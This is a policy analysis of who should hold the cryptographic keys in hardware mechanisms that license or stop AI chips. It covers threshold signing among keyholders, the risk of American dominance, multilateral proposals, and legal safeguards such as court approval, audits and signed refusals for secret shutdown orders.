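### Choosing the keyholders

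Companies understand the technology and could answer within minutes, but they need licences and contracts from governments. Judges are harder for a minister to influence, but they are slow, and if they had to sign a licence every week, AI systems would depend on a court to keep running. Judges are therefore better suited to approving a long shutdown than a routine renewal. A university or human rights group has less to gain from abusing a key, though it would struggle to protect one from an intelligence agency. Rival states are the hardest for any one government to command, but each may withhold its signature to win a concession on something else.

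Having several keyholders can give a false impression of independence. Suppose that the five keyholders are an American chip maker, an American cloud company, an American university, a European court and a Brazilian standards body, and that three must sign. The US government could bind the first three with one law, and those three are enough both to keep the chips running and to stop them, so the other two keys would offer no protection against it.

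No government should be able to command *k* or more keyholders, or *n* − *k* + 1 or more. With five keyholders, a system that requires three signatures can tolerate a government that commands two of them, while one that requires two or four signatures can tolerate a government that commands only one. Requiring a bare majority is therefore the best choice against a state that might want either to stop the chips or to keep them running.

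A government can control a keyholder outside its legal jurisdiction. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court works in the Netherlands, but he lost his email account because of American sanctions. A European keyholder that depends on American software, banks or funding may give in to similar pressure, and two such keyholders may give in together.

States could also have unequal numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a new rule, because other states could otherwise pass one that slowed the type of chip or model that one country mostly used. They give the blocking share as *n* − *k* votes, where *k* of *n* votes can pass a rule, but it takes one more. If seven of ten votes can pass a rule, a state needs four to block it. A group of smaller states might share one key.

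For licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused to sign. That would protect a country's hospitals from a hostile neighbour, but it would also let a state that sheltered a dangerous project keep its chips running against everyone else's wishes.

None of this helps if one country can put a hidden flaw in the device. For two blocs that distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie propose that each supply its own guarantee processor and that the chip lock whenever the two processors give different answers. The cost of the guarantee processors might rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, and either bloc could stop a chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

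### Would shared keys reduce American power?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that AI chips could require regular signatures to keep operating and could lock themselves outside approved areas. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, objects that remote tracking and shutdown would be "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the US government could subpoena the chips' location data from them or, in a war, order them to disable chips abroad. Kellerman compares this to the F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but depends on software updates, maintenance and intelligence that pass through the United States.

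The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) argues that controls need not belong to one country. It promises "genuinely multilateral control", in which chips accept only rules the parties have agreed on. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, says that the usual alternative, tight limits on access to AI, can itself "entrench power asymmetries". If buyers could prove how they were using their chips, exporters would have less reason to refuse to sell to them.

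The reply works for a finished system whose chips leave the factory with several states' keys inside, but it is much weaker for the years before that. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that starts with American export rules requiring secure hardware in certain foreign data centres, and only later moves to international control. At first, the US government and American companies would hold the keys. Sharing control would mean giving up a power they already had, and the cryptography could not force them to do that. Petrie and colleagues suggest it might take a serious AI incident or a shared fear of instability.

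Some versions would share control only among a limited group of states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes an agreement among the states that make advanced chips, which could require every party to approve a large training run before the chips start. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies that dominate chip production are mostly in countries allied with the United States. A Dutch or Taiwanese veto would still meaningfully limit the United States, but it would do little for developing countries, many of which already worry about being left behind in access to computing, according to the legal site Lawfare.

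Four of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include approval in advance. Kellerman also expects American leverage to fade if China develops good alternatives to Nvidia's chips. But those alternatives would also weaken any safety agreement built on American chips, unless China held one of the keys and put the same controls in its own chips.

### Legal limits on the orders

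Even when several parties hold the keys, the law must specify when they may use them. The July 2026 kill switch bill would let one official order a shutdown before a court reviews it. Legislators could instead require a judge's approval first, with a short exception for emergencies. They could also limit the purposes of an order, set an expiry date, and require notice to users, published counts of orders, and outside audits.

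LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a strong form of prior approval for the government's own AI. Congress would ban AI from certain sensitive work, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, with exceptions for lower-risk systems and for testing. It would vote on every other system the president wanted to use. Each approval could specify the permitted users and purposes, require regular reports and expire on a set date, and it could be cancelled if its terms were breached. Congress could attach the same conditions to a programme of demands on AI companies. However, Congress is too slow to approve individual orders, and LawAI concedes that it is gridlocked and short of technical staff.

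Many orders to companies are secret, which weakens some of these safeguards far more than others.

| Safeguard | Does it work when the order is secret? |
|---|---|
| Prior court approval | Yes, but the judge may hear only the government's side |
| Limit on purpose | Only if a judge or auditor can see how officials use the power |
| Expiry date | Yes, particularly if the technology enforces it |
| Notice to users | No, until the secrecy ends |
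| Published counts | Partly, though ranges that start at zero may hide whether there were any orders |
| Outside audit | Yes, if the auditor has security clearance, full access and someone independent to report to |

A court's secret approval needs support from the other safeguards. From 2006, the American surveillance court repeatedly authorised the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. After a leak made the programme public in 2013, people outside the government could challenge it, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never allowed it. A security-cleared lawyer arguing against the government from the start might have raised the same objection years earlier.

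The number of orders is a poor measure of their scale, since one order could cover a single account or a million chips. An auditor can find out more by comparing the orders with what the company's machines did. Vodafone Greece lacked the software to make this comparison when intruders tapped its network.

A government can keep monitoring secret more easily than a shutdown, which users notice at once. Even so, it could hide its part in a shutdown if the chips use expiring licences. If four of five keyholders must sign each renewal, the government would need only to persuade two to withhold their signatures and blame a technical fault. There would be no stop order for a court to review or a company to count.

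To prevent a state from secretly approving two conflicting updates, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each keyholder's signing device give a serial number to everything it signs. The numbers could also help an auditor check on the keyholders. If a keyholder had published numbers 41, 42 and 44, the auditor would know that a secret signature existed and could ask to see it. The law could also require keyholders to sign every refusal, with a reason. Two keyholders who let a licence lapse would then have to record a false reason or explain to the auditor why they had signed nothing.
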